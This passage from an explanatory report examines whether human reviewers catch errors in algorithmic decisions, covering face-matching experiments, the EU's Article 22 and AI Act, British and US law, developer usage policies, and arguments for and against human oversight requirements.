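Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether seeing a verdict on a pair of faces affects people's own judgement. They showed 12 pairs to 343 volunteers. Some volunteers saw the pairs unlabelled, while others saw each pair labelled as a match or a non-match, supposedly by a computer or another person. The researchers assigned the labels regardless of the truth, so that each pair was labelled a match for half of these volunteers and a non-match for the other half.

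| Label | False pairs accepted | True pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The volunteers' sensitivity did not detectably change, so they seem to have compared the faces just as well with a label as without one. But a "same person" label shifted their criterion, so they accepted faces that looked less alike as a match. If the label increased errors by the same proportion in the 1,000-match example, reviewers would accept about 28 of the 100 false matches instead of 21.

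Labels from another person influenced volunteers as much as labels from a computer, although more volunteers distrusted other people's judgement than the computer's. In British policing, an investigator checks a match after an operator has approved it, so the operator's approval may influence the investigator's judgement.

Asking reviewers to judge each pair before they see the system's verdict does not fully solve the problem. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 people judge 78 pairs, then showed them an automated verdict for each and let them change their answers. The participants knew that the verdicts were right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% after they saw the verdicts, but they would have done better by accepting every verdict.

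When the verdict was wrong, participants' accuracy fell by 31% to 45% of its original level, depending on how long they had seen the faces. People who had guessed were about five times as likely to switch to the wrong answer as those who had felt sure. The test included only six wrong verdicts. Participants could no longer see the faces when they reconsidered, which probably made the verdict harder to resist.

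Poor images may also increase the software's influence. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that the software's decision swayed people more when masks covered part of the faces. A blurred still from a security camera could well have a similar effect, though masks and blur hide different details.

### Whether to show a score

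Mueller and colleagues compared two ways of presenting face-matching software's results. They used 160 pairs of faces that reflected London's ethnic mix, and only 16 pairs showed different people. One group saw a similarity score and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but those who saw only the label were more inclined to answer "match". People who saw a score could tell which results were borderline, and changed their confidence less in those cases. The software was right about every pair, and participants knew it was extremely accurate, yet none of them got every pair right.

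A score can also mislead, as the "93% match" did in Robert Dillon's case. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people pictures of a criminal and three presumably innocent candidates. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the criminal, but they were no more likely to pick him as the culprit.

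In the other task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time, and one as a military veteran. Of the participants who picked someone, 51% chose the man with the record of similar crimes, compared with 26% and 23% for the others. A criminal record therefore seems to sway people more than a score does. However, the men in this task were Black and those in the score task were white, so the faces may explain part of the difference. Most participants also failed an attention check.

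The layout of the search results may also affect how often reviewers choose the wrong person. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, had 180 people look for a face in lists of 50, modelled on the Italian police system. When the person was absent, participants wrongly chose somebody in 28% of lists that showed many faces at once, and in about 40% of those that showed faces singly or four at a time. These findings are evidence against Stewart and Kukucka's recommendation to show candidates one by one, as police often do with eyewitnesses.

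Naser and colleagues found no significant overall effect of showing similarity percentages. But when people saw one face at a time, the rate of false identifications was 24% without percentages, 44% with them, and 52% when people were shown them but told to ignore them. Each of these groups had only 20 people, and the test for whether the effect differed between layouts narrowly missed statistical significance. The study therefore doesn't establish that the percentages are harmless.

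### Passport staff and candidate lists

People who compare faces for a living are not always better at it than other people. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) found that Australian passport officers accepted 14% of fraudulent photographs when the person was standing in front of them. The officers also did no better than students when comparing photographs.

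A year later, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested a task closer to a police search. Software from Cognitec, which supplies Britain's police database search, searched more than a million passport photographs and returned lists of eight candidates. Half of the lists contained the right person. Participants had 18 seconds to find that person or say that nobody matched.

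| Group | Number tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review matches | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

A reviewer who answered "nobody matches" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport officers, but would have caught no frauds. The officers checked about 60 such lists a day at work. Years of service made no difference to their individual scores, which ranged from 20% to 85%.

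The task was hard partly because two-thirds of the applicants were children, teenagers or young adults, whose faces change quickly, and the adult photographs were taken almost ten years apart on average. But ageing cannot explain the many mistakes people also made when the right person was absent. White and colleagues think people made those mistakes because the software had found very good lookalikes in its huge database.

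### Training and specialist examiners

The seven specialists did better mainly because they chose the wrong face less often. They missed the right person about as often as everyone else. That skill is useful when a false match could lead to an arrest. However, the group was small, and the study could not separate the effect of training from that of natural talent.

Examiners can train for several years, according to *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (2026), and in the best-known tests they perform about as well as leading algorithms. Stewart and Kukucka describe the benefits of ordinary training as small and inconsistent, and say that experience helps only if people learn whether they were right. Passport officers, for example, may never learn that they accepted a false match.

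Many users of face recognition have no training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government audit, in which only 5% of the FBI agents who used it had completed a formal course, and untrained staff at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Because people vary so much in ability, White and colleagues' proposal to test staff and give this work to those who are good at it looks cheaper and more promising than a short course for everybody.

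Agencies could also collect human and machine judgements independently and then combine them. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) describes earlier research in which combining one specialist's ratings with one algorithm's gave perfect accuracy. The combination works because the specialist and the algorithm make different mistakes, and it helps less if the specialist sees the algorithm's result first.

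### Errors across ethnic groups

People tend to be better at recognising faces from their own ethnic group. *The Effects of Handedness Consistency* (2025) reports that recent reviews found this effect reliable but small. White and colleagues unexpectedly found the opposite in their candidate lists, where participants correctly judged 52% of non-white faces and 48% of white ones. They suggest this was probably because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white faces to search and found closer lookalikes.

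Reviewers who catch the same share of false matches in every group would leave the software's bias in place. In the British laboratory test, the false positive rates at a threshold of 0.80 were 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. If reviewers caught 79% of these errors in both groups, the rates would fall to about 2.1% and 0.02%. Far fewer innocent people would come under suspicion, but the ratio between the two rates would stay the same. Reviewers would reduce that ratio only if they were better at rejecting false matches of Black women than of white women, and a mostly white staff might be slightly worse at it.

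### Admissions officers who were not swayed

Experts do not always follow a score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with admissions officers at a selective American university during the 2022 admissions round. Two similarly accurate models rated each applicant's chance of admission from 1 to 10, and the officers saw one of the ratings, chosen at random.

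The models gave different ratings to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants, and those ratings differed by about two points on average. When officers saw the higher rating, they admitted 0.42 percentage points more of these applicants, a difference that chance could easily explain. Larger differences between the ratings did not produce a consistent effect either.

This is strong evidence against blind deference, because the decisions were real and the ratings were random. But the results can't rule out a smaller effect of one percentage point. Officers admitted only about 4% of the applicants in this group, so an effect of that size would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

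The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and school records, and the university presented the rating as a rough guide to where to focus. Like the child-protection workers in Allegheny County, they had plenty of information that the model lacked. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the officers used the ratings sensibly or mostly ignored them, and the experiment did not test whether officers could spot a wrong rating.

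## Rules that reserve decisions for people, and the arguments over them

Since 2018, European Union law has prohibited software from making most important decisions about people without human involvement. Britain had the same rule until February 2026, when it began to allow most such decisions as long as people can ask for human review. The United States has no general law, but federal guidance and some state laws require human review in particular settings. All these rules depend on reviewers doing more than approving the software's output, yet hardly any require agencies to measure how often reviewers catch its mistakes.

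### The European ban on purely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A separate directive contains a similar rule for police and prosecutors.

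The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an agency could have someone approve every decision without reviewing it. In joint guidance from 2018, European data protection regulators said that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Article 22 applied to Uber's dismissal of drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud, because the staff's part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

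In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with another way of avoiding the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decision itself, since lenders chose whom to lend to.

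The judges disagreed, holding that "decision" is a broad enough term to include calculating a score, and that software alone had produced OQ's score. They also relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because lenders drew so strongly on the score, producing it was itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, OQ could not get an explanation from either company, since SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender would be unable to. They added that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies whether or not anyone complains.

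This was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result. A company that claims this information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

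The SCHUFA ruling could affect welfare scores, dialect reports and AI-text detectors, though the case concerned a private agency that sold scores to separate companies. How strongly officials draw on a score is a question of fact. A German asylum official who asks about a dialect report and weighs the applicant's answers probably complies with the ruling, while a university that punishes students on a detector's score alone probably does not. The Court set no figure for how often people must follow a score before it counts as the decision, so an agency might encourage staff to override a few flags just to look independent.

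The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. Under its draft, a company could have treated an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise draft by the member states then dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations over the final text would follow. For now, the existing Article 22 still applies.

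### Reviewers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR by setting requirements for the reviewers. It classes many systems used in policing, asylum, public benefits, education and the courts as "high-risk". Detectors of AI-written coursework may not be included, because the relevant education category covers cheating "during tests".

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. The Commission's *Article 26* requires agencies and companies that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system works, and to tell people that they are subject to it.

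These sensible duties concern what overseers are equipped to do. Neither article sets a minimum for how many of the software's mistakes overseers must catch, so an agency could satisfy Article 14 with overseers who understand automation bias but still accept most of those mistakes.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes searching for a face in a database or a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The waiver could take away the protection where people need it most, because a false match in these settings can lead to arrest or removal from the country.

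The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. This resembles the British arrangement of an operator and an investigator. The word "separately" matters because experiments have found that reviewers are more likely to call two faces a match if they know someone else has done so.

Police who search recorded images for a suspect will also need approval from a judge or a similar authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They won't need approval for the first identification of a potential suspect from "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence". This exception probably covers the most ordinary kind of search, in which detectives have a picture from a shop's security camera but don't know the person's name.

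Two other safeguards will cover those searches. Police must record each use in the case file, which would fill the gaps that inspectors found in British records. They also may not make a decision with adverse legal effects for someone "based solely" on the match. This second safeguard is weaker than it sounds. Police in Florida could have met it when they arrested Robert Dillon, because they had both a face match and a witness who had picked him from a line-up.

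None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of them in July 2026, days before the first were due to start:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for policing, asylum, benefits, education and similar uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
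| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 (unchanged) |

Older systems have to comply sooner if their owners significantly change the design after the rules start. Germany's dialect software, which dates from 2017, may therefore have until 2030. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready, which made compliance harder than expected. They said they did not want to reduce protection, but the 16-month delay for systems used in policing, asylum and benefits does reduce it in the meantime.

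The 2026 regulation lets agencies that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Developers of these systems could already do so. Without such data, an agency cannot work out whether its false positive rate is higher for one ethnic group than another.

### Britain's right to ask for a person

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to rely on most of the legal grounds for using personal data when they let software alone make significant decisions. They must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if asked. The old restrictions still apply to sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone, so an organisation generally cannot let software alone make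 a decision that relies on a face match.

A decision counts as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision came from profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Police can skip the usual notice to the person affected if, for example, it would obstruct an investigation, but they must then have a human reconsider the decision as soon as practicable.

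The change moves much of the work of finding mistakes from the organisation to the person affected. Suppose software wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If a tenth of them ask for a review, and careful reviewers correct 80% of those errors, 80 people get the right result. If rushed officials look at every case and correct only 20% of the errors, 200 people do. In this example, review on request corrects more errors only if more than a quarter of those affected ask for it. In the Dutch benefits office's sample of 600 childcare claims, 67 people, or 11%, had objected or asked for a review.

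No comprehensive law yet deals specifically with police face searches. The government promised one in November 2026, but until Parliament passes it, the rule that officers must find other evidence before acting on a match remains police guidance. Putting that rule into the new law and requiring police to publish their match thresholds would address two of the clearest problems with the current system.

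### American guidance and state laws

Federal agencies must follow a memorandum on AI that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test such systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them and train the staff who operate them. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, a timely human review for people who want to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply or stop using any system that didn't comply, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements.

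The memorandum does not bind city police or county sheriffs, who made most of the known wrongful arrests after face matches, but states have written their own rules for them. A 2020 Washington State law requires "meaningful human review" when public agencies use face recognition for decisions with legal effects. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision. The law also bars police from using a match as the only basis for probable cause.

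Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, likewise forbids police to rely on a match alone and requires additional, independently obtained evidence. This comes closer to addressing what went wrong in the known cases, but it could still be disputed whether a line-up built around the software's candidate is independent. The Detroit settlement avoids that dispute by barring warrants based only on a match and a line-up.

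Courts have been more permissive about risk scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores when sentencing, provided that the scores did not determine the sentence and that reports containing them warned of their limitations. Such warnings are easy to add, but a warning about face matches did not prevent wrongful arrests in Detroit.

### What AI developers require

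Officials can now score someone by pasting a case file into a chatbot instead of using a specialised product. However, OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include education, essential government services, migration and law enforcement. Google's policy for generative AI also requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights in high-risk fields.

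Anthropic's September 2025 policy is more specific about who must do the review. In fields such as law, insurance and academic admissions, "a qualified professional in that field must review the content or decision" before it becomes final. The company also forbids some uses altogether, including decisions about parole or sentencing.

These policies show that the developers themselves do not think their models should decide such cases alone. The policies are much weaker as protection, because a developer may be able to see that a customer is scoring benefit claims, but not how long an official then spent reading the files. They also make the customer responsible for the review, which makes it easier for the developer to avoid blame if something goes wrong.

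### Four positions

Amnesty International and the ACLU want police to stop using face recognition. They object partly to its errors, but also because even perfectly accurate cameras would make it easier to track everyone who attends a protest, which human review could not correct. The AI Act has included some bans on police and predictive uses since February 2025. One covers predicting that someone will commit a crime from a profile or personality traits alone. Another covers live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people. A ban prevents correct matches as well as false ones.

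EDRi wants to keep Article 22 as a prohibition, so that a person must make the decision whether or not anyone asks. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defended a version of this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argued that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, and that software doesn't meet this condition, however accurate it is, because unlike a human judge it could never be a defendant.

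The British government prefers to guarantee human review on request. This lets staff concentrate on people who object, instead of checking thousands of decisions that nobody disputes. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued for a strong right to challenge automated decisions, modelled on the protections that courts and agencies already offer. Such a right would work best for someone who knows about the decision and can wait for an answer, and would be of little use to someone police have already arrested.

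Aziz Huq, an American legal scholar, argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people may be better served by a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". On this view, insisting on a human decision where a machine errs less means accepting avoidable mistakes. In a 2018 simulation with New York bail records, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that following an algorithm could have cut the number of people jailed by up to 42% without any more missed court dates. But this was a simulation of past cases, and it evaluated decisions by how well they predict, which is only part of what people want from a court.

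The four positions can apply to different uses. A city could ban live cameras, require a person to approve arrests, offer review of parking fines on request, and automatically award benefits to people who clearly qualify. People disagree most over cases like welfare investigations, where errors cause serious but usually reversible harm and there are too many files to review each one carefully.

Governments and campaigners similarly demand that a person decide whom a weapon attacks. American military policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Accounts differ on what Presidents Trump and Xi agreed when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions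 made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That phrase could mean that a person must approve every strike, or only that a general must be able to switch the system off.

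### Arguments for a human decision

The most practical argument for human review is that people catch the software's errors. They do catch many, as the experiments with face matches found, but they also reject correct results and do worse after seeing a wrong verdict. Whether review improves decisions overall depends mostly on what information the reviewer has that the software lacks. Child-protection workers who had spoken to the caller corrected many wrong scores, while people who saw only the facts behind a risk score usually made the predictions less accurate.

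People can also weigh circumstances that a form does not cover. A caseworker may realise that a claimant missed a deadline because she was in hospital. But this freedom also makes decisions inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), an American study of asylum decisions, found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one immigration judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. Most of that gap cannot have come from differences between the applicants.

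Human judgment does not protect people from discrimination either. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that wrote a program in the 1980s to sort applications based on its staff's past choices. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff had done so before it. Amsterdam's caseworkers were also biased when the city tested them. Replacing the software with the people whose decisions it learned from would bring back the original bias.

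Biased people and biased software pose different risks. Caseworkers have different prejudices, so an applicant who meets a hostile one may find a fairer one on appeal. A biased program applies the same bias to every case, so the people it harms have no fairer decision-maker to turn to. But anyone with access to the program can measure its bias precisely by running 10,000 altered files through it, which nobody can do with a caseworker.

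A third argument concerns who answers for a decision. An official can give reasons, face questions in court and lose their job, none of which makes sense for software. But officials can also avoid responsibility by giving the software's flag as their only reason. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that they may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own part in the outcome.

The opposite problem is that the official gets all the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

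In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian properly, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Police said the driver had been streaming a television programme, so there was some basis for the blame. But Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a machine that nearly always works, which people are known to do badly.

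An investigator who trusts a false face match could easily end up in the same position. The investigator did not choose the threshold, buy the software or decide how many cases to handle in a week. Disciplining the investigator may be fair, but it would not change those choices.

The last argument, based on dignity, is that someone who stands to lose their home or liberty should be able to explain themselves to a person who can understand what that loss means. This would be a reason for a human decision even if software were more accurate. The argument is much weaker when the person deciding never meets or hears from the person affected, as with the operators who checked face matches and the listeners who checked English tests.

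There is also evidence that people's sense of fairness depends only partly on whether the judge is human. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked members of the public to rate the fairness of imagined legal proceedings. People rated human judges fairer than AI judges, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave understandable reasons. The gap seemed to come mostly from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness. A benefits office that sent a standard letter signed by a human might well seem less fair than software that let people reply. The cases in the study were imagined, though, and someone facing prison might care more about having a human judge.

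### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad tools

Ben Green, whose experiment with risk scores is described above, used these doubts to argue against the rules themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them.

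Green's more original claim is that the rules can do harm. If a tool is too inaccurate or biased to use alone, adding a reviewer makes it legally and politically acceptable without making it much better. Vendors can then say that their product only advises, and agencies can say that a person decides. The Home Office defended the biased face search in Britain in this way, emphasising trained staff at every step. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a human is involved, but accept that humans often oversee such systems poorly. This is close to Green's concern, because trust rises whether or not the reviewer is any good.

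He proposes that before an agency uses a tool, it should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the plan. An agency that could not show that its reviewers caught errors would have to find a tool safe enough to use without reviewers, or use no tool.

Amsterdam came close to trying this with its welfare model. The city acted on the evidence and stopped when the trial went badly. It gave less weight to public input, having gone ahead with the trial against the advice of its Participation Council.

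Several replies to Green seem at least partly right. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price pointed out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people in automated systems do more than correct errors. They may be there to keep things going when the software fails, slow a process down, give reasons or treat someone with respect. A reviewer who doesn't improve accuracy may still be worth having for one of these purposes, but the agency should then say which one and not present the reviewer as a safeguard against mistakes.

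Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepted that overseers are unreliable but thought that institutions could be designed to allow for this. Democracies already distrust their officials, so they limit officials' terms, require them to give reasons and let courts review what they do. Laux suggested treating AI overseers the same way. This is compatible with Green's proposal, though Laux was more hopeful about what individual overseers can achieve.

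Public approval is also a weaker safeguard than evidence. Dutch politicians demanded the crackdown on benefit fraud that ruined thousands of families, and they would probably have approved the model used in it. Some immigrants can't vote, and people on welfare are easily outvoted. Green's test would protect both groups better if a regulator or court could also reject a tool whose errors fell too heavily on one group.

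Another problem is that Green's test applies only to the new tool, not to the officials it would replace. Nobody had to prove that Miami's immigration judges were consistent before they started hearing cases. If an agency must run expensive trials to introduce a moderately good tool but can keep a worse human process without testing it, the worse process will harm some people. The fairest version would test both the tool and the officials, as Amsterdam did.

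### What would make review real

Reviewers need the authority to reject a flag, and rejecting one should take no more justification than accepting one. Polish job-centre advisers were formally allowed to override the computer, but some managers discouraged it. An agency can check its forms for similar discouragement. If overriding requires a written explanation and a supervisor's signature, while agreeing takes one click, most busy reviewers will agree.

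Human review often takes less staff time than agencies suggest. British police had about 216,000 lists of possible face matches to review in a year. If two people each spent ten minutes on every list, the work would take 72,000 hours, or about 45 full-time staff working 1,600 hours a year. That is roughly one per police force in England and Wales. Following up the plausible matches would take much longer, but police are already supposed to do that.

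Reviewers need evidence that the software did not use, such as an alibi, a phone record, a student's drafts or a conversation with the family. Spending more time on the same two photographs will not help much if the faces look alike. Where no other evidence exists, the reviewer cannot offer much protection, and the agency should treat the flag as too weak to act on. Reviewers should also look for evidence that could clear the person, and whoever makes the final decision should see it.

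Training has to cover the particular system, including how often it is wrong and for whom. People quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warned that oversight depends on people having enough "AI literacy, training and authority" to notice that something is wrong. A German asylum official would not have learned from a general course on AI that a dialect report can't distinguish a Syrian from a Jordanian near the border. Practice helps only if people find out whether they were right, so agencies should tell reviewers how their past cases turned out.

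Recording reasons lets others check a reviewer's work later. Ideally, reviewers would record their own view before seeing the score, as caseworkers in Allegheny County do. Later checks also depend on how long records are kept. The AI Act requires agencies to keep a system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. Police arrested Dillon more than eight months after the face search that produced his name, so logs kept for only six months could have been deleted before he knew he needed them.

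Agencies should also measure how often reviewers override the software, but the rate means little by itself. Suppose a system raises 1,000 flags, of which 300 are false, and two reviewers each reject 300 flags. One examines the cases carefully, while the other rejects flags at random:

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| False flags rejected | 240 | 90 |
| Correct flags rejected | 60 | 210 |
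| False flags left | 60 | 210 |
| Precision after review | 91% | 70% |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 30%, but the one who overrides at random has left precision unchanged. A rate near zero is a warning sign if the system is known to make many mistakes, but a higher rate shows only that reviewers sometimes disagree with the system.

An agency can test whether human review is a working safeguard or a formality by mixing cases with known answers into the ordinary work. Airports already do this by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A police force could plant false face matches among the real ones and count how many its staff reject, while making sure that nobody acts on the planted matches. If staff rejected 40 out of 50, the true rate would probably be between 67% and 89%, which is precise enough to tell a safeguard from a formality. Comparing ethnic groups would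 take more cases. With 50 per group, even a difference between 80% and 65% could easily be due to chance.
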